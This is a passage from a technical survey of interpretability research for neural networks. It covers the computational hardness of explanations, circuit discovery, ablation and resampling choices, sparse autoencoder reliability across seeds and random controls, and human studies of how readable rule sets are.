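With no guards, the total is −3.5 and the answer is "no". A guard in A leaves only B–C unwatched, which raises the total to −0.5, but the answer is still "no". Guards in A and B raise the total to 0.5, and the answer becomes "yes". The smallest change that reverses the answer is therefore the smallest team of guards. The same construction works for any museum, so a fast program that always found the smallest change to a network's input would also solve every vertex cover problem. Barceló and colleagues use this argument with a slightly longer network built from "and" and "not" neurons.

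This proof does not depend on dense connections. Each hidden neuron has only two nonzero weights, and a tree of two-input "and" neurons could replace the output neuron. Barceló and colleagues make their network fully connected by adding weights of zero. Training sparse networks would therefore not remove this kind of hardness. The museum network is also easy to understand, since it answers "yes" when every corridor has someone watching it. A person can know this and still be unable to find the smallest change for a museum with 1,000 rooms.

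The problem is easier if the museum has only a few guards. Any unwatched corridor needs a guard at one of its two ends, so we can try each end in turn and repeat with the next unwatched corridor. With k guards, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations to try, or 1,024 for ten guards, however large the museum is. Vertex cover is therefore fixed-parameter tractable.

Other networks encode problems for which no such shortcut seems to exist, and depth makes a difference. Barceló and colleagues proved that, when k is the parameter, finding small changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They assumed that a hierarchy of complexity classes based on majority-vote circuits does not collapse, and they considered only networks whose weights have few digits. Their result does not show that each added layer makes a network harder to explain.

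### Finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study similar questions about a network's internal parts. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network when all the others are removed. Deciding whether such a circuit of at most u neurons exists is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for every input. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, or a small set to patch, is also NP-complete for a single input.

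Keeping the network shallow does not make a small sufficient circuit easy to find. Under standard assumptions, the search stays hard even when the parameters include the depth, the number of inputs and the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. For example, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

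Some useful searches are tractable:

- A program can find all the neurons that are active on one set of examples and inactive on another by checking each neuron on each example.
- It can find a circuit that works for one input, together with one neuron that the circuit cannot do without. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit. A similar search works for patching.
- It can check whether an answer survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen set, if that set is small. A set of ten neurons has only 1,024 subsets.

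A quasi-minimal circuit can be found quickly by removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. If removing the 41st of 100 neurons changes the answer, that neuron and the 59 not yet removed form a circuit. The 41st neuron is necessary to it, but 50 of the others might not be. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, which also removes parts one at a time, produces interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

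An NP-complete search can still be practical. A program can translate it into a satisfiability problem, which involves deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and solvers for these problems often work well. Restricting the question also helps. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that uses network verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. This method doesn't have to search for a circuit or show that it works on every input.

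### Checking extracted rules

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This applies to rules that set ranges for single inputs, rules that use weighted sums, and M-of-N rules, which count how many conditions are met.

Finding a counterexample is hard because its activation pattern isn't known in advance. For any one pattern, the network is a linear formula, so a program can quickly check for a counterexample by solving linear inequalities. If a network had only a few thousand patterns and the program could list them, it could check each in turn.

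Wurm also proved a co-NP-completeness result for networks of on-off neurons, but the proof for ordinary if-then rules is not very informative about networks. It puts a hard logical formula into the "if" part of the rule and an impossible conclusion into the "then" part. Whatever the network, the rule holds only if nothing satisfies the formula. The proof for ReLU networks is more informative because it puts the formula into the network and keeps the rule simple.

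Wurm also proved that no finite list of true rules of this kind can completely determine a ReLU network's numerical outputs, unless the network always gives the same output. Suppose a network outputs 2x for x between 0 and 1, and a rule limits the output there to between 0 and 2. A network that outputs x up to 0.5 and 3x − 1 afterwards satisfies the same rule. Narrower rules would allow less variation but never eliminate it. The theorem doesn't apply to linear formulas, which tie the output directly to the input, and it doesn't prevent a short list of rules from determining when the lending neuron fires.

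### From hard cases to ordinary ones

These proofs show that no fast algorithm can explain every network, assuming that the standard beliefs about complexity are right. They don't show that a typical trained network is hard to explain, and Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Kolárik and colleagues used a solver that had to prove co-NP claims, yet it explained many decisions by deep networks within minutes.

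Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which circuit-search programs gave inconsistent or unfaithful results. However, a program can also fail on an easy problem because its method is poor. Counting patterns and connections in trained networks gives more direct evidence.

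### How many patterns training produces

Hanin and Rolnick derived a limit on the average number of activation regions in a ReLU network with random weights. For N neurons and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, the average number per unit volume in a sufficiently large cube of inputs is at most

(T·N)ᵈ / d!,

where T is a constant. The limit depends on the number of neurons but not directly on how many layers they form. It requires that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks, and makes four further assumptions:

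1. The weights come from a continuous distribution.
2. So do the biases, even for someone who already knows all the weights and the other biases.
3. The gradient of each neuron's total with respect to the input is bounded on average, everywhere in the input space.
4. The biases do not concentrate too heavily around particular values.

T depends on the bounds in the last two assumptions. For the whole input space, a rougher argument gives an average of about Nᵈ/d! regions. That is about 43,700 for the 4-16-16-1 network, which has 32 hidden neurons, while the folding construction described earlier guarantees at least 644,352 for the best choice of weights.

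Folding requires a neuron's total to cross its firing threshold repeatedly as the input changes. This takes either very steep gradients or precisely matched weights and biases. Random weights rarely have these properties, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient-based training does not easily produce them.

Training could still break the assumptions, because the bounds on gradients and biases may not stay the same. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat slices of the input space, each containing the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, dipped slightly, then recovered and changed little over 20 passes through the data. For three layers of 20 neurons, N²/2 is 1,800, although such a network could in principle divide a slice into as many as 211³ regions, or about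 9.4 million. Training on corrupted or random data also left the counts close to their starting values.

A two-dimensional slice is much simpler than the full space of 784 pixels. If a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's limit is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable patterns, so it rules out nothing. For 3,000 neurons and 784 inputs, Nᵈ/d! is around 10⁷⁹⁶, compared with 10⁹⁰³ conceivable patterns, and both are too many to list. The result makes exact region-by-region explanations more plausible for networks with a handful of inputs, but helps little with image classifiers.

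However, many regions may be nearly interchangeable. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions had linear formulas similar to those of nearby regions. It also notes that training choices affect the number and size of the regions. Merging similar regions would make the list shorter but less exact.

A network with few regions can still be hard to read. A network without any nonlinearity has only one region, but if it has 1,000 inputs, the formula for that region has 1,000 coefficients.

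### How many inputs matter to a transformer neuron

A dense neuron might be easier to describe if most of its inputs hardly affected it. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) tested this on MLP neurons in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers split each neuron's total into contributions from the parts that write to the residual stream before it, where a part is either an earlier MLP neuron or one dimension of an attention layer's output. They scored the influence of part s on neuron i by

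(wᵢ · uₛ)² × Var(cₛ).

Here wᵢ contains the neuron's input weights, uₛ is the direction in which the part writes, and cₛ is the part's activation after normalisation. A part scores highly if its activation varies a lot and it writes in a direction that the neuron reads.

Knittel and Pfister then kept only the highest-scoring parts and fixed the others at their average activations. With 5% of the parts, the neuron's new total still distinguished active from inactive cases with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. Even 25% of the parts, chosen at random, did worse, with an AUC of roughly 0.7 to 0.86 in the models' middle layers. In the first layer, the top 1% was almost enough, because the neurons there respond mainly to the current token and its position.

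The researchers also applied these restrictions to every MLP layer at once, which lets errors build up. The table shows roughly how small the share could get before the model's predictions began worsening quickly. The part counts are for a neuron in the last layer and are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Parts before the neuron | Share kept at the turning point | Parts kept |
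|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 43,000 | 5–10% | 2,150–4,300 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 119,000 | 5–10% | 5,900–11,900 |
| GPT-2 Large | 225,000 | about 15% | 33,800 |
| GPT-2 XL | 378,000 | about 15% | 56,600 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133,000 | 15–25% | 20,000–33,300 |

Knittel and Pfister conclude that neurons depend on sparse sets of earlier parts, but these sets are large in absolute terms. A neuron in GPT-2 Small reads only 768 numbers from the residual stream, so even 2,150 parts outnumber its own weights. The number of parts also grows with model size in GPT-2, though some of this growth may reflect errors building up over more layers.

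The effective fan-in, meaning the number of parts that are both influential and active, is lower for any one input. If a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small keeps 10% of its parts and 5% of those are active, it depends on about 200 parts at a time. Knittel and Pfister found that switching off all but the most active 5% of earlier neurons barely changed their results. A person might be able to read 200 contributions to one activation, but the list changes with the input.

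These figures are upper limits, since a better way of choosing parts might need fewer. They also show only that the chosen parts are sufficient when the others stay at their averages. A different test can give a very different figure. For example, the pronoun circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found grew from six components to 150 under an adversarial test.

### How long the rules are

For neurons with very few inputs, Soegeng and colleagues measured the length of the rules directly. Each rule in TT-Sparse is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is one or more conditions joined by "and". The table gives averages per neuron over 28 datasets and five training runs, and the maximum number of alternatives a neuron can need for each number of inputs. The last column treats input patterns missing from the training data as don't-cares.

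| Inputs | Most alternatives possible | Average alternatives | Average conditions | Average conditions with don't-cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.59 | 3.02 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.33 | 5.57 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.63 | 10.51 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 20 | 5.65 | 19.24 | 7.13 |

At six inputs, the average neuron needs 28% of the alternatives that the worst case would require, but the average number of conditions still grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 with each added input. Five data points are too few to support a forecast, but if growth continued at the last of these rates, a neuron with 20 inputs would need about 90,000 conditions. The data do show that a rule can be much shorter than the worst case and still grow exponentially. Don't-cares reduce the growth factor to between 1.4 and 1.5.

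These neurons also had a limit on their inputs throughout training, so they may not resemble neurons in dense networks. Soegeng and colleagues argue that networks trained without such a limit spread information over all their connections, which would explain why pruning them after training worked badly. Knittel and Pfister's results suggest that information is more concentrated than that, but their results are for language models, and thousands of parts remained in place.

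### What to measure in a larger model

Knittel and Pfister studied models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones show the same sparsity. Researchers could answer this by sampling neurons from every layer of several models in one family, up to a current large model, and finding the smallest number of earlier parts needed to reproduce each neuron's activation to a fixed accuracy on new text. If that number levels off as the models grow, density is less of an obstacle than one would expect from the wiring. If it keeps rising as it did from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL, larger models will be harder to describe neuron by neuron.

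The same study would need to measure the length of the shortest accurate rule for each neuron, allowing rules that use counting and weights as well as "and" and "or". It would also need to test whether people can say what the remaining inputs represent, because a neuron with only five strong inputs is still hard to understand if all five are polysemantic.

Researchers need a different test for circuit search. They could use exact solvers to find the smallest circuit in small trained networks and record how the solving time grows with network size. If it grows much more slowly than for networks with random weights, or for networks built to encode problems like the museum's, then training produces structure that a search can exploit.

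## Does the explanation match what the network does?

Even if trained networks have short descriptions, researchers still have to check that a particular description is right. To check how a network reaches its answers, and not only what they are, most researchers use ablation. They remove a part of the network, or set it to a fixed value, and see what changes. Different ablation tests can give opposite results for the same explanation.

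### Two parts that back each other up

Suppose a network uses two internal parts, A and B, to detect whether a text is a question. Each part outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the network outputs min(1, A + B), the earlier "either is enough" function. The table shows the network's output under three tests when the text is a question, with removed parts set to zero.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficiency: remove everything else | Necessity: remove the circuit | Minimality: remove everything else and one part of the circuit |
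|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (pass) | 1 (fail) | 0 (pass) |
| B | 1 (pass) | 1 (fail) | 0 (pass) |
| A and B | 1 (pass) | 0 (pass) | 1 (fail) |

No circuit passes all three tests. Someone who reports A alone has found a circuit that works, but would wrongly expect damaging A to change the answer. Reporting both parts avoids that mistake, but a program that searches for the smallest sufficient circuit will never return both.

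Adversarial ablation exposes parts that cancel each other, but it doesn't reveal the backup. Circuit A passes the test because no setting of B can change an answer that is already 1. Bushnaq and colleagues adopted the adversarial test partly so that they could combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

### What to put in a removed part's place

The verdict also depends on what replaces a removed part. Suppose half of all texts are questions, so that A and B each average 0.5. Removing both while the network reads a question gives these results:

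| Replacement | Values of A and B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Resampled from one random text | Both 0 or both 1 | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Resampled from a text that isn't a question | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When the two parts are replaced with their mean values, they seem unnecessary, because two half-strength signals add up to a full one, a combination no real text would produce. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore take replacement values from a chosen second input, so that each part has a value it could really take. They point out that the choice of second input largely defines the task. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, a second prompt with a random name tests how the model prefers "Mary" to that name, not how it chooses between "Mary" and "John".

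Resampling can still put a circuit in an unrealistic situation, because some of its inputs come from one text and some from another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads researchers to pick the wrong circuit. They took published circuits for four tasks in language models and made alternatives of the same size by replacing some of the parts. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they used resampling to measure how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, for the task about years, a correct answer.

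The table shows how often the faithfulness score preferred the rival that did worse on the new prompts.

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the task about years, scores based on zeros were no better than chance, and the circuits they wrongly ranked higher did 25.5 percentage points worse on average. The comparison favours resampling, since the final check also used it. Even so, among circuits found by four existing search programs, resampling ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

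Some of these cases are disagreements between two measures rather than mistakes. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 51%, a circuit that gives it 49% changes the answer with a KL divergence of 0.0008, while a circuit that gives it 90% keeps the answer with a divergence of 0.49. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference. To test whether the altered inputs also contributed, they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, and the wrong preference reversed in 96.

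### Benchmarks and networks with a known answer

A researcher can avoid relying on ablation scores by training a network to contain a known circuit and checking whether a method finds it. MIB includes one such network, for the task of choosing the right name. It also scores circuits in ordinary language models by

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the alternative, and "empty" means that every part has been replaced. If m is 4 for the model and 0 for the empty circuit, a circuit with m = 3 scores 0.75 and one with m = 5 scores 1.25. MIB calculates f for circuits of ten sizes and summarises it in two ways. One summary rewards high values and so prefers the circuit that scores 1.25. The other measures the distance from 1 and treats both circuits as equally wrong, which suits explanation better.

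These are some of the results for the name task. AUC measures whether a method ranks the known circuit's connections above the others.

| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
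| Edge attribution patching, resampled | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching has the best distance on GPT-2 Small but does worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. The columns come from different networks, so this doesn't prove that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong, but a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together, as the example of backup parts A and B shows.

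Another part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. For instance, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. If a method has found the activations that represent the carry, replacing them with those from the model's run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table shows how often such swaps gave the expected answer, averaged over layers.

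| Variable and model | Directions trained for this test | Single dimensions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2 2B | 76% | 63% | 54% |
| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Carried digit, Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% |

The trained directions have an advantage because they were trained to optimise the measure the benchmark reports. The comparison between single dimensions and SAE features is fairer, because the same program chose which of them to swap. On these tasks, publicly available SAEs brought no benefit over the model's own coordinates.

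*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging several methods' scores helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The method that discarded these connections performed unevenly, which a single average over tasks would hide. Its distance was 0.08 or less on eight of the nine combinations of model and task it attempted, but 0.45 on the ninth, Llama answering questions about colours, where plain edge attribution patching had scored 0.09.

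After finding the right parts of a network, researchers still need to explain what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this step, again using networks with known circuits.

### Disagreement between methods and between seeds

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. As the earlier examples showed, two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more often. This gives users fewer conflicts to resolve, but it changes the network, and two methods can agree on a misleading answer.

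Disagreement between two runs of the same method is harder to excuse. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

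By this standard, two SAEs for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Some of these features, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had accurate descriptions. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

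The design of the SAE affects these figures. Earlier work using smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, and that overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

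One-to-one matching can make two SAEs look more different than they are, because a feature in one may correspond to a mixture of features in the other. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, rewrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features from another SAE trained with a different seed. These combinations reproduced 57% of the graph of connections between two layers, measured by squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. The two SAEs therefore share much of their information but divide it into features differently, so the names given to individual features still depend on the seed.

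### Controls with random parts

If an SAE finds what a network has learned, it should do worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, much as earlier researchers had randomised weights to test saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict where each feature was active.

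The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. The gap was wider in small models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. A control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

The overlap arises partly because features in random networks tend to respond to one token or a few, so "fires on the word 'the'" is an easy and accurate description. In trained networks, features respond to more varied tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its text, in which case an SAE could be describing that structure correctly. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, but their result means that a high average description score is not enough to show that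 a feature reflects something learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training, but only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions.

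| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that lowers the training loss. Two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the constrained directions can still learn a lot. This objection doesn't apply to the versions with completely fixed parts, although the rest of each SAE could still learn.

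The experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and it is most likely to miss rare features, including any that represent a rare but dangerous behaviour.

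### Many circuits for one network

Circuits have a similar problem, and in a tiny network researchers can count the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the gates matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such assignments each, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

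They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping activations had the effects one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Many of the 85 circuits may not be competing explanations. If a network had ten interchangeable parts, any selection of one or more would be sufficient, giving 1,023 circuits for essentially one mechanism. The choice of logic gates adds ambiguity. A neuron that sums two on-off inputs counts how many are on, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we call it "on" from 1 upwards and an AND gate if we call it "on" only at 2, but both readings leave out the counting.

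However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

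Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only needs to predict or control a network can likewise accept several explanations. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs further tests to tell them apart. For example, the explanations "A alone" and "A and B" both pass a sufficiency test but predict different results when A is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with all the properties they look for would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but only if such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

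### Features that switch on and off

An attribution graph can also correctly predict the effect of a small change but mispredict the effect of removing a feature. Such graphs are first-order, meaning they extrapolate linearly from the network's current state. Li tested this on TopK SAEs.

Suppose k = 2 and the encoder gives four features scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. The SAE keeps the two highest, so the feature activations are 5, 3, 0 and 0. Suppose that removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.1. The third feature replaces the second, and the activations become 5, 0, 3 and 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original two features selected, so it predicts 5, 2.8, 0 and 0. The error in its predicted change is about 97% as large as the actual change, even though it predicts the scores exactly.

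Li defines a score's margin as the distance it must move to change the selection. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to every score, including those of inactive features, then selects the top k again. Across five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair, selecting again reduced the median error in the predicted feature changes from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. With ReLU SAEs, which have no sudden cutoff, the standard graph's error was 0.075, so most of the problem comes from the TopK rule.

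Better predictions of features did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put each graph's predicted features back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the change in its preference for the correct verb form. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

The example with four features helps explain this. The scores barely moved, which suggests the model's own activations hardly changed, yet the SAE replaced one direction with another at nearly full strength. In the real model, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct also changes and cancels most of this jump. The test held that part fixed, so the jump reached the output.

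The features missing from the standard graph are therefore a serious problem for predicting which features will switch on, but much less of a problem for predicting this output. The test covered one task in one small model. Li's SAEs used TopK or ReLU, while the graphs of Claude described earlier used JumpReLU. JumpReLU also has a cutoff, so the same problem may affect those graphs to a different degree. For a few interventions, researchers can run the relevant layer again instead of using the approximation. This took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

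### What would favour one method over another

No comparison yet covers all the families of methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, but circuit searches by faithfulness or speed. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that circuit programs save their results in incompatible formats, a practical obstacle to comparison, and offers shared software to connect them. MIB's published results don't include weight decompositions, extracted rules or sparse models linked to dense ones.

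A fairer comparison would apply every method to the same set of networks, whose known mechanisms include backup parts, cancelling parts and features in superposition. Each method would produce an explanation of the same length, and researchers would use it to predict the network's output after changes that were not used to build or choose the explanation. They would repeat this with several seeds and with random controls.

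Weight decomposition would have a stronger case than transcoders if its predictions stayed accurate under new kinds of ablation where transcoders failed, and if different seeds gave the same predictions despite their different components. SAEs and transcoders would need to beat both single dimensions and versions with random parts, especially on rare features. The important result for sparse training would be a circuit in the sparse model that correctly predicts which changes to the dense model alter its answer. Rules and surrogates that describe only outputs can't predict the effect of removing an internal part. But if they matched the network's answers on new inputs with a much shorter description, they would be the better choice for someone who needs only those answers.

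## Can people understand and use the explanations?

An explanation can match a network's computation exactly and still be unhelpful, because nobody can understand it or because a simpler tool does the same job better.

### Explaining every part and every combination

Merry and colleagues propose a test for whether a model can be explained at all. They treat the model as a graph of calculations and explain it piece by piece. Each explanation pairs a claim about one piece, such as "this part makes the risk rise with age," with evidence for the claim, which can be a mathematical proof or an experiment such as an ablation. A complete explanation needs two kinds of coverage:

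- Structural coverage means that the claims about individual pieces cover every node in the graph.
- Compositional coverage means that a further claim explains each combination of pieces, up to a claim about the whole model.

Both are necessary because someone could know that one piece calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, but not know whether the model adds or multiplies them.

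Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. Their explanation has 12 claims about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the whole model. One claim is that each additional year of age raises the risk by 7% to 8%, or roughly doubles it over ten years.

Each part of a regression with 10,000 coefficients is equally simple. Anyone can understand that one more unit of some input adds 0.02 to the output. But the whole model can only be described as the sum of 10,000 contributions, and a reader learns almost nothing from that true description about why the model made a prediction. Sorting the inputs into groups, such as laboratory results and medications, might help, but 10,000 arbitrary inputs may not form any meaningful groups. Merry and colleagues conclude that such a model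 is most likely not explainable in a useful sense, though they allow for exceptions.

The regression still technically achieves both kinds of coverage. An explanation of the 4-16-16-1 network arguably would too, with one claim giving the weights of each of its 33 neurons and another stating that each layer feeds the next. These explanations fail a separate requirement, that the intended audience can understand the explanation and use it for its purpose. The audience judges whether an explanation meets this requirement, and Merry and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not assess whether an explanation is useful.

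They also present the test as sufficient but not necessary for explainability, so a model that fails it might still be explainable. The test therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that dense networks are not inherently explainable, and neither does the count of edge subsets discussed earlier.

### How long a rule set can be

Experiments can test whether people can follow an explanation. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rule sets about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule, from the longer report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recommends either spices or both vegetables and grains if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny.

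Each question asked participants to predict what the rules would recommend (simulation), check a given recommendation (verification), or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right (counterfactual). Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not take too long over any one question. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

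The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Medical rules | Food rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

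New concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 to 9 seconds. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length was significant only for the food rules, but according to the p-values in their table, it was significant only for the medical rules.

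People were faster when the rules spelled out a condition each time than when they used a named concept, although the researchers had expected names to help by replacing long conditions. Looking up a definition may have taken longer than reading a longer line, and each named concept appeared only twice, so participants had little chance to benefit from learning it. This could be a problem for explanations built from features, because an attribution graph can introduce dozens of unfamiliar concepts at once. Someone who studies the same model for months would have more time to learn them.

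None of the changes in the table had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants took longer instead of making mistakes. The type of question affected accuracy much more. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times higher for simulation questions than for counterfactual ones. Someone who got 90% of the simulation questions right would be expected to get 62% to 69% of the counterfactual ones right, and guessing would score 50%. A rejected applicant would ask counterfactual questions, as would an auditor checking whether a different race would have changed a decision.

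Soegeng and colleagues cite this study for their limit of 50 conditions, but it gives no such limit. The number may come from its longest rule sets, which had ten lines with five recommendation terms each, but people could still use those. Soegeng and colleagues also count the conditions in the rules, not the terms in the recommendations. The 50-condition limit therefore doesn't show whether one of their models is readable.

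Longer rules may still cause errors. In an earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), with 600 people, accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of house-price predictions in which people had more trouble simulating longer models accurately, and other studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. In Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, the measure of simplicity that best matched people's performance seemed to vary between datasets. A single limit is therefore unlikely to suit every task.

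### Readable models can still mislead

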